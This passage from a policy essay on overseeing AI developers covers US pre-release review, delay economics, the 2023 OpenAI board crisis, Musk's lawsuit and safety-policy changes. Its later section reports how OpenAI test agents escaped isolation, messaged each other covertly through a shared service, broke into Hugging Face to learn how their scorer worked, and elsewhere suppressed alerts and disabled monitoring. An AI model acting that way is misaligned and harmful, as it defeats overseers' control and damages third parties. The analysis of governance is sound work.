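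CNA quotes Altman as saying, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." He did not object to testing. He had a point, because a test of a model produces evidence that a developer can answer, while a decision about a particular customer may depend only on an official's opinion of that customer. It also lets officials favour some businesses over others. But there is a good safety reason to give some customers access first. If a model finds vulnerabilities better than people do, the operators of power grids and hospitals should have time to repair their systems before attackers can use it. Anthropic had chosen its early customers for Mythos on this basis. The government could get the same benefit by publishing who qualifies, for instance any operator of critical infrastructure whose identity the developer has verified, and letting the developer apply the rule.

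### What the federal government can block now

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with cybersecurity and requires agencies to create a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

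The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so the government can't use the order to block a release. But the order doesn't change agencies' existing legal powers, including the export controls that Lutnick used. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's path. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, but it may reasonably fear a letter like the one Anthropic received. It is still uncertain whether a court would uphold such a letter, for the reasons the Harvard Law Review gives.

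The White House finished the detailed framework in August and decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished in September. Fortune (2026) adds that the public and much of the industry didn't know the covered models, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The government has sound reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn what to look for. Those reasons don't justify keeping secret the level of risk it considers unacceptable.

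Other arrangements rest on agreements with individual companies. Anthropic has promised government testers staff support, computing power and earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to pre-release evaluations. In October, federal agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes these practices as voluntary too.

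CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is poorly equipped for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. One director lost the job in April within days of being hired, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting director since. It has stopped publishing its reports on models. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This may bring the centre more attention, but it makes its findings look less independent.

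On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, a bill that would give the government power to review AI models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before first releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

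### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps show when a hold like the one on Fable 5 would be justified. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. Suppose keeping a model off the market costs $20 million a day in lost revenue and lost benefits to users, so an 18-day delay costs $360 million. Suppose also that the model has some chance, *p*, of causing $10 billion of harm, and that the delay halves this chance because the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards.

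The delay prevents expected harm of ½ × *p* × $10 billion, or *p* × $5 billion. This equals the delay's cost of $360 million when *p* is 7.2%, so the delay is worth its cost only if the chance of harm is higher. If the possible harm is $100 billion, the break-even chance falls to 0.72%. In general, the break-even chance is the cost of the delay divided by the product of the possible harm and the share of the risk that the delay removes. The table shows how much this share matters.

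| Possible harm | Break-even chance if an 18-day delay halves the risk | Break-even chance if it removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 72% | Never pays |
| $10 billion | 7.2% | 36% |
| $100 billion | 0.72% | 3.6% |

The disagreement about Fable 5 is largely about how much of the risk its suspension removed. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, taking Fable 5 offline removed almost none of the risk and wasn't justified, even if the possible harm was enormous. If the bypass gave attackers abilities that no other public model had, the suspension may have removed most of the risk, and even a small chance of disaster would justify it. A delay can also add to the risk. The organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks had been using it for defence, and some vulnerabilities may have stayed open longer as a result.

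The same method applies to the fallible reviewer from the earlier example, who wrongly held about 14 safe models for every unsafe one stopped. A held model therefore had roughly a 6.5% chance of being unsafe. If every unsafe model would do $10 billion of harm, an 18-day hold that halved the risk would prevent an expected $325 million of harm and cost $360 million. A 16-day hold with the same effect would just about break even. If the harm were $100 billion, the 18-day hold would prevent about nine times as much expected harm as it cost. An error-prone reviewer can therefore be worth having when the potential harm is catastrophic, but may do more harm than good when the stakes are lower.

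This calculation probably understates the case for delay slightly, because most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe that kills thousands. It also requires more precision than anyone has. With $100 billion at stake, the reviewer would need to tell a 0.5% chance from a 1% chance, and no existing test of a model comes close to that. The calculation is more useful for comparing remedies. For example, a week's hold that removes half the risk has a break-even chance of 2.8% with $10 billion at stake, and a condition that leaves the model online may cost even less.

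### What a better reviewer would need

The reviewer needs access to the safeguarded model, a version without the safeguards and the developer's own test results. Comparing the two versions would have shown how much of Mythos 5's ability the bypass unlocked. Anthropic has promised the government early access to its models and safeguards, but a company can withdraw such a promise, and the reviewer most needs access from companies that wouldn't volunteer it. The reviewer also needs a way to receive findings after release from outsiders such as Amazon's researchers, and should pass them to the developer at once.

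Access is of little use without enough qualified staff. Anthropic and OpenAI together launched five models from 9 to 26 June, and a small team can't examine that many closely in under three weeks. At the illustrative cost of $20 million a day, shortening one unnecessary delay by a day would save twice CAISSI's annual budget. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. These organisations could still do work that needs no classified information, leaving the government's specialists free for the rest.

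A stated standard would tell developers what they have to fix and tell a court what to check. Anthropic has proposed one for bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools already allow?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
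- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question by Anthropic's account, and high on the first two by the officials' account. The standard wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but both sides would have known which experiment to run. A government should be wary of adopting it unchanged, since the companies drafting it would also be subject to it. If a model is compared only with existing tools, every developer may match the most dangerous model already on sale, and the risk can rise a little with each release without any release failing the test. The reviewer should therefore also set an absolute limit.

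Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice", so Anthropic could not tell its customers when the models would return. The executive order's 30 days are better, and may cost little if the government tests a model while the developer is preparing the launch. If the 60 days possible under the Gottheimer bill began only when the model was ready, they would cost $1.2 billion at $20 million a day. That would raise the break-even chance to 24% for a $10 billion harm and 2.4% for a $100 billion one.

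Letting the developer go ahead when the government misses its deadline protects companies from an agency that never decides. But a reviewer with too few staff would then let models through by running out of time, and a developer could make this more likely by handing over documents late. The review period should therefore start only when the reviewer has everything it asked for. If the reviewer has found a serious danger but hasn't finished testing by the deadline, it should be able to ask a judge for a short extension, much as Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide on suspensions.

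## Does removal work when the company resists?

A company can keep selling its existing products when a reviewer halts a release, but if an overseer dismisses the chief executive, someone else has to run the company, and employees may refuse to follow. OpenAI's board ran into this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and agreed four days later to take him back. No court has found the dismissal unlawful, so the case is a good test of whether a legal power of removal is enough when the company resists.

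### Four days in November 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. According to business school professors Wade and Bach (2023), Microsoft had bought 49% of the subsidiary for $10 billion. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote on who ran the company. The nonprofit's six directors held that power. They were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive without proving misconduct.

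On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as the board's chair but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned the same day. The main reason they gave in their public statement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.

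Investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse their decision. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees signed at first, and the total soon passed 700. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

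Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the remaining seat. Altman got his job back but did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

Sutskever changed this account in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that before the dismissal he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and drew heavily on material from Murati. The directors therefore had much more evidence than their statement suggested. Sutskever also testified that the board was inexperienced, that it rushed the process, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly about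 the outcome. Toner and McCauley testified about the decision when the case went to trial in 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but the jury never had to decide whether they had been right.

### What the outside review found

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

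The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had accurately described its reasons in its public statement, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The directors had expected removing him to ease internal management problems. They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not warned important stakeholders or let Altman answer their concerns. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

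If this is right, the case is weak evidence about release decisions, because the directors weren't trying to stop a model. It doesn't show whether dismissing a chief executive over a reckless release would lead to safer releases. We also don't know whether 700 people would have defended Altman if the board had shown them test results he had ignored. Some might have sided with the testers, but others might have been even angrier, because a dispute over a release would have threatened the company's next product as well as its leader.

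The case is still relevant to safety despite the review. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. In a joint statement responding to the review, she and McCauley said that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024). A board that can't trust its chief executive's reports can't supervise releases, even if no particular release is in dispute. Whether Altman misled the directors is contested, and outsiders can't settle it from a short summary that OpenAI published on behalf of a board that owed its seats to the deal for his return.

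### Why a lawful dismissal failed

After Sutskever changed sides, the three outsiders still had a majority on the four-member board, so they could legally have kept Altman out. But doing so might have left them in charge of a company with almost no staff.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign believable. An engineer who resigns alone in protest gives up a salary and loses touch with colleagues, while the company hires a replacement. If a rich partner will employ the whole team, the engineer can keep much the same job and colleagues. Once most people are expected to leave, staying becomes the riskier choice. OpenAI's staff were also about to sell some of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that money at risk, so they had a financial reason to sign the letter in addition to any loyalty they may have felt to him.

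The board couldn't have prevented this by contract. California, where OpenAI is based, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Microsoft also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the team could have resumed its work there without starting again.

The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024) describes the employee revolt as following an "unexplained exit". Staff had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. The directors may have said little for legal reasons or to protect the people who had given them information, but they could still have prepared a short account of a few incidents without identifying anyone. With so much money at stake, that might not have won over a majority, but it could have divided the staff enough to make a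 mass departure less likely.

The OpenAI directors who removed Altman also lacked a successor whom the staff would accept. Murati signed the letter demanding his return, and Shear was an outsider with no following at OpenAI. A successor needs to agree in advance to serve even if the staff object, and should preferably know the evidence. The directors also needed assurance from each other that they would stand by the decision, because Sutskever's reversal weakened their case more than any investor's complaint did.

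Secrecy caused part of the trouble, but Toner has said the directors feared that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reports the lawyers' criticism that the directors gave him no chance to address their concerns. He could hardly have done so without learning of the plans. The board could have reduced this conflict between secrecy and a hearing by suspending Altman without warning, appointing an investigator the same day and promising a decision within a month. Altman would then have had a hearing. Staff might have revolted anyway, but a temporary suspension would have given them less reason to leave at once.

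Days after Altman's reinstatement, Wade and Bach argued that acting clumsily did not make the directors wrong. In their view, the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, so they were right to intervene if they sincerely believed that Altman was taking the company away from it. This is a fair defence of the decision to act, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs the dismissal to last.

### What an outside overseer would face

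An outside overseer would face some of the same resistance as OpenAI's board, because it can't make engineers work for someone they dislike either. The table compares a trust or nonprofit parent that can replace directors, a regulator that can ban someone from the industry, and a reviewer that can only halt a release.

| Problem in 2023 | Trust or nonprofit parent | Regulator with a power to ban | Reviewer halting a release |
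|---|---|---|---|
| Staff threaten to leave together | Likely | Likely | Possible, but they keep their leader |
| A partner hires the dismissed leader | Possible | No, if the ban covers the partner | No one is dismissed |
| The overseer gives few reasons | Possible | Less likely if the law requires notice and a hearing | Depends on the law |
| Nobody acceptable can take over | Possible | Possible | No successor needed |
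| The company rehires the leader | Possible | No, while the ban lasts | No one is dismissed |

The clearest difference is that a regulator can prevent rehiring. A regulator's ban, such as the orders that keep people out of American banking, binds the company, its directors and anyone else the law covers. If a regulator had banned Altman from working for any developer of advanced AI, Microsoft could not have hired him on Sunday and OpenAI could not have taken him back on Tuesday. His colleagues could still have moved to Microsoft, but the move might have been less attractive without him to lead them.

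Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could keep replacing directors until the board dismissed the chief executive, but its vote would not stop a later board from bringing him back. The trustees could prevent this only by continuing to elect directors who opposed it, perhaps while staff threatened to leave and stockholders looked for a way to change the trust. Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic, also develop AI and could hire its researchers. The OpenAI Foundation would face the same problem, and its leaders would have to resist even larger financial interests than in 2023. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, about ten times as much as in the share sale planned before Altman's dismissal. Brockman testified at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, AP reports.

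Outside regulators are better protected from a company's staff and investors than the 2023 directors were. Three of those directors resigned after employees demanded it, but staff and investors can't bargain over regulators' positions. The company can still complain to politicians, and a government that fears losing its leading AI developer might tell the regulator to back down. Anthropic's trustees are partly protected. They can't lose their positions just because the staff object, but they may resign if they think a long fight will wreck the company.

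A regulator's ban holds better than a board's vote partly because the regulator has to prove more before imposing it. According to WilmerHale, the board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not require it. Under the standard of American banking law, a regulator would have had to prove serious misconduct at a hearing, and Sutskever's memo would have been only a starting point. So even if a regulator had had the power to ban Altman in November 2023, it might not have been able to use it.

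Before a trust or nonprofit parent announces a dismissal, it probably needs evidence it can share, a successor who will stay if staff object, and directors who won't change sides. It should also know how the company's main partners will react. Even then, employees may be able to force the leader's return if most of them own valuable shares and could move together to another employer.

### Elon Musk's attempt to remove Altman through a court

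Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor.

Three weeks before the trial, Musk's *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026) listed the orders he would seek if he won. He wanted Altman removed from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs at the company. He also wanted them to give their gains to the charity, and the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. Finally, he wanted the court to order OpenAI to keep its founding commitments, including "safety-first AI development", and to retain authority over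 any future product release that affected those commitments, which would be close to a power of review. Musk cited earlier cases in which California courts had removed charities' directors.

OpenAI (2026) answered that Musk had no right to ask for any director's removal, because Section 5223 of California's Corporations Code allows only another director, a sufficient number of the charity's members or the attorney general to seek it. The attorney general had brought both of the removal cases that Musk cited. OpenAI also objected that a judge who supervised its releases would have to "evaluate and police future business decisions as they arise", without any clear limit, and would displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

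The objection about who may sue looks strong. The objection about supervision is weaker in general, since courts sometimes appoint monitors to oversee an organisation for years. It is stronger against the order Musk proposed, because "safety-first" is so vague that a judge would have had to write a safety standard before deciding which models to stop.

The court dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so it neither cleared Altman nor decided whether he should keep his job. Nine jurors reached that finding unanimously on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation. The cut-off dates for the claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors found that any harm to Musk had happened before then. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. Mondaq's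 *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that, under the verdict form, jurors who found the claims late were not to consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

Musk promised to appeal, but he normally could not do so until the court had also dealt with his remaining claims in the case, that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to Mondaq's account, which covers events up to August, the judge had not issued one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. The judge has also appointed a mediator, who could help the parties settle the whole dispute. If Musk does appeal, the advisory verdict will carry no formal weight with the higher court, according to Shari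 Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026).

The suit is weak evidence against removal by courts in general. Musk was a competitor complaining about events that were years old, and an attorney general who acted promptly would avoid both problems. But the suit shows how slowly a court may decide. Altman ran OpenAI throughout the case, and the company released several generations of models in that time. Even if Musk had won, the judge would have faced the same problem that defeated the board, because a court that removes a chief executive can't order hundreds of engineers to stay.

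### Would staff resist a veto in the same way?

Staff and investors can also fight a ruling that stops a release. A long delay reduces revenue and the value of employees' shares, and researchers who have worked on a model for a year may leave if nobody can use it. However, staff have less reason to leave together than they would if their chief executive were removed. The company still sells its older models, and a few weeks of extra testing might get the new one approved.

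Staff resignations would also do less to reverse a veto than to reverse a removal. In 2023 the staff could offer to stay if the directors brought Altman back. Under a veto, they could resign and still not get the model released, unless another company had the right to use it. Because of Microsoft's licence, a veto that bound only OpenAI might have let a partner launch something very similar. A reviewer therefore needs authority over everyone who could release the model.

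The few known cases support the view that companies resist a veto less than a removal. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the company had not pushed back when the committee requested delays. Anthropic objected strongly to the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but switched both models off. Staff did not threaten a mass departure in either case. But these were mild tests, and a reviewer who permanently banned a company's main product would probably meet much stronger opposition.

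A veto also leaves the resisting managers in charge of the company. They can lobby politicians, challenge the ruling in court or ask for the reviewers' removal. If the reviewers are company directors, as most members of OpenAI's safety committee are, staff could demand that they resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. If managers release the model despite a veto, the overseer may still have to try to remove them, but it would have a specific breach to show the staff, which OpenAI's board did not have in 2023.

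### Did the failed dismissal still change OpenAI?

A defender of removal can argue that the directors lost the fight over Altman but still changed how OpenAI was governed. He accepted an outside investigation and spent more than three months off the board. In March 2024 the new board added three directors from outside the company: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created new committees. OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway as it grew, but the crisis probably made them happen sooner.

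The new directors had more experience of running large organisations than the old ones, which may have made the board more competent but not necessarily more careful about safety. Caputo thought in 2024 that the replacements seemed less worried about catastrophic harm. He also reported that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers had left since the old board's departure. Some may have left for other reasons, such as offers from competitors or disagreements about computing resources, so we can't attribute every departure to the change of directors. Still, it is hard to present this as a success for the directors who voted for the dismissal.

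The failure may also have made later threats of removal less believable. Altman and his staff learned that they could reverse a board's decision within days, and any future OpenAI director knows this too. Wade and Bach called AI safety the clear loser and predicted that people with serious concerns would struggle to get a hearing in Silicon Valley. That now looks too pessimistic, since OpenAI's nonprofit has gained a safety committee that can halt releases, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests. But the committee's power covers only models, so it would not help the foundation's directors keep a dismissed chief executive from returning.

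## Does oversight reach safety policies, training and internal use?

A model can do serious harm before anyone proposes to release it. In July 2026, during tests inside OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack, so outsiders had no release decision to overturn.

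### How the tests turned into an attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. As usual in such tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. However, they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

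In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for ways to cheat. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code. Hugging Face found that they had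 accessed five customer datasets but not affected other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

### The decisions people made

OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack, although the agents' behaviour surprised the company. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, where they found agents using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level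 control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

| Decision | Who made it | Who could have reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the models with some safeguards off and a shared service within reach | Not public | Chief executive, board, safety committee |
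| Run these tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning | Not public | Chief executive, board, safety committee |
| Continue after the alert of 27 June | On-call staff advised it | Senior managers or the committee, if someone had told them |
| Resume on 7 July after the repair | Not public | Chief executive, board or committee, if someone had told them |

Resuming the tests on 7 July looks like the worst of these decisions. The on-call staff in June had to judge an odd alert quickly, but by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its systems. It restarted the tests after fixing the known flaws, although models that had found one way out might well find another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the communication between agents mattered. It accepts that some early signals could have led it to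 respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The lack of monitoring may have mattered even more. OpenAI already had systems that checked some of its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

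No public authority could review these decisions. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August. The US government was examining GPT-5.6 before its public launch on 9 July, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards took part in the attack two days later. There is no public sign that the officials knew about the June alert. So even officials examining one of the models involved don't seem to have discovered the danger, probably because they were considering who should have access to the finished product.

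OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had broader authority. The restructuring agreements, as Not For Private Gain quotes them, put it in charge of overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment", which would include tests like these. But it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, whether it approved the testing arrangements or whether it had any say in the restart. OpenAI says only that its investigation and repairs after the attack went through its usual safety governance, which includes the committee. If the leaders handling incidents didn't grasp the problem in early July, they are unlikely to have explained it to a committee of part-time directors.

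### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its internal testing. The state makes two claims, neither of which depends on OpenAI having released anything. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

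According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 cases. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and objects that the suit singles it out. That objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, although METR's figures suggest that few other incidents were on this scale.

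The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return any money or property it obtained unlawfully and surrender its profits from the alleged violations, and it seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be only $400,000. But the court might count very differently. In a case over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, California courts counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson ended up owing about $302 million. The order to change practices would matter more for safety than the money. It could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its most capable models, which none of the powers to review releases would do.

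A judge would have to decide what counts as adequate testing, and could start with OpenAI's own account of its repairs. By August it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious danger within 30 minutes of an alert. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that on 20 September OpenAI took only minutes to detect an agent escaping during a training run, but the run continued for another two hours. If that is true, OpenAI's new procedure either failed or didn't cover the run. The Associated Press reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An order that only required monitoring might therefore not be enough.

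### When a company changes its own rules

A change to a safety policy can affect every later model without involving any particular release. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The February 2026 revision dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety.

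Anthropic's argument about competition is serious. If the most careful developer stops, less careful ones may take the lead, and the careful company loses its influence over the technology and the rules. But the same argument would justify almost any relaxation of a safety policy, and a company that earns billions from staying ahead has an obvious reason to believe it. The old pledge to pause was also meant for this situation, since such a promise is only needed when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

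OpenAI, by contrast, kept its Preparedness Framework when it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" and points out that it lacks the older framework's rule on halting development at the Critical threshold. The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it releases. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on testing, while the newer one says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

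Having two documents isn't necessarily a retreat, because a company can do more than the law requires. The coalition also complains that the newer document leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities, but this matters less, since OpenAI refers readers to the older framework for who decides on deployment. The complaint about enforcement is stronger, because OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates the narrower document but may face none for breaking its broader promises. Other developers have the same incentive to put their modest promises in the enforceable document and keep the ambitious ones voluntary.

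### Should an outsider be able to reverse the change?

An outsider who wanted to restore Anthropic's pledge would need a standard for judging the change. No law required the pledge, so dropping it openly broke no law. An overseer could compare the new policy with the old one and forbid any weakening, but companies would then learn to promise as little as possible. Companies also need to be able to drop rules that prove useless, since a test that seemed important in 2023 may not be informative about a model built in 2026.

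The law can more easily deal with a company that leaves a published promise in place but breaks it. California alleges that OpenAI did this by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored when they were not. That kind of legal claim protects people who relied on the promise, but it can't stop a company from announcing a worse policy and following it.

A process standard would help with announced changes. SB 53 already requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Requiring the explanation 30 or 60 days before a weaker rule took effect would be better, because directors, trustees, staff and regulators could object while the old rule still applied. The law could also stop a company from relaxing a rule for a model it is already testing. OpenAI could still have written new standards for Astra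 in August, when it had none for Critical models, but no developer could relax a threshold that its latest model had just crossed.

Reversing a change on its merits would be appropriate only where someone has set a standard independent of the company. Legislators could set a minimum, such as requiring developers to contain certain models securely before testing them with safeguards off. The mission-only rule for OpenAI's directors is another standard. Under it, the safety committee could ask whether a weaker policy serves the mission and require evidence that a competitor would fill the gap. It is still unclear whether OpenAI considers a change to its framework a "safety and security" decision.

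Anthropic's trustees have less power over policy. Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving changes, so the trustees could give their views but couldn't veto a change. If they wanted the pledge restored, they would have to elect directors who agreed.

### What each kind of oversight would have caught

A reviewer limited to releases might never examine a policy change. It could ask for records of earlier incidents before approving a model, which would give the developer some reason to behave well during development. But the main model in the July attack would never have reached the reviewer.

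Overseers can remove people for any kind of conduct, but they first have to learn about it and work out who was responsible. A change of policy is public, and the directors who approved it are easy to identify, so removal may suit policy decisions better than testing. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff let the run continue. A chief executive might deserve more blame for leaving them without monitoring or clear instructions, but an overseer would have to show that the chief executive knew of the risk. OpenAI's plan after the attack includes clarifying who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, which would make it much easier for overseers to hold someone responsible.

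A board can act on both testing and policy, but it depends on managers for information, and in this case some managers were uninformed. The directors could have asked to be told of every loss of control within a day, or sent their own experts to look at the test environment. Whether they knew about most of the 80 incidents isn't public. If they learned about them only from the investigation, they lacked the information they needed to act.

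### Review before training and testing

Outsiders could review dangerous work earlier by requiring a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a planned activity is acceptably safe. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to produce the case, and the regulator has to accept it before the installation can operate.

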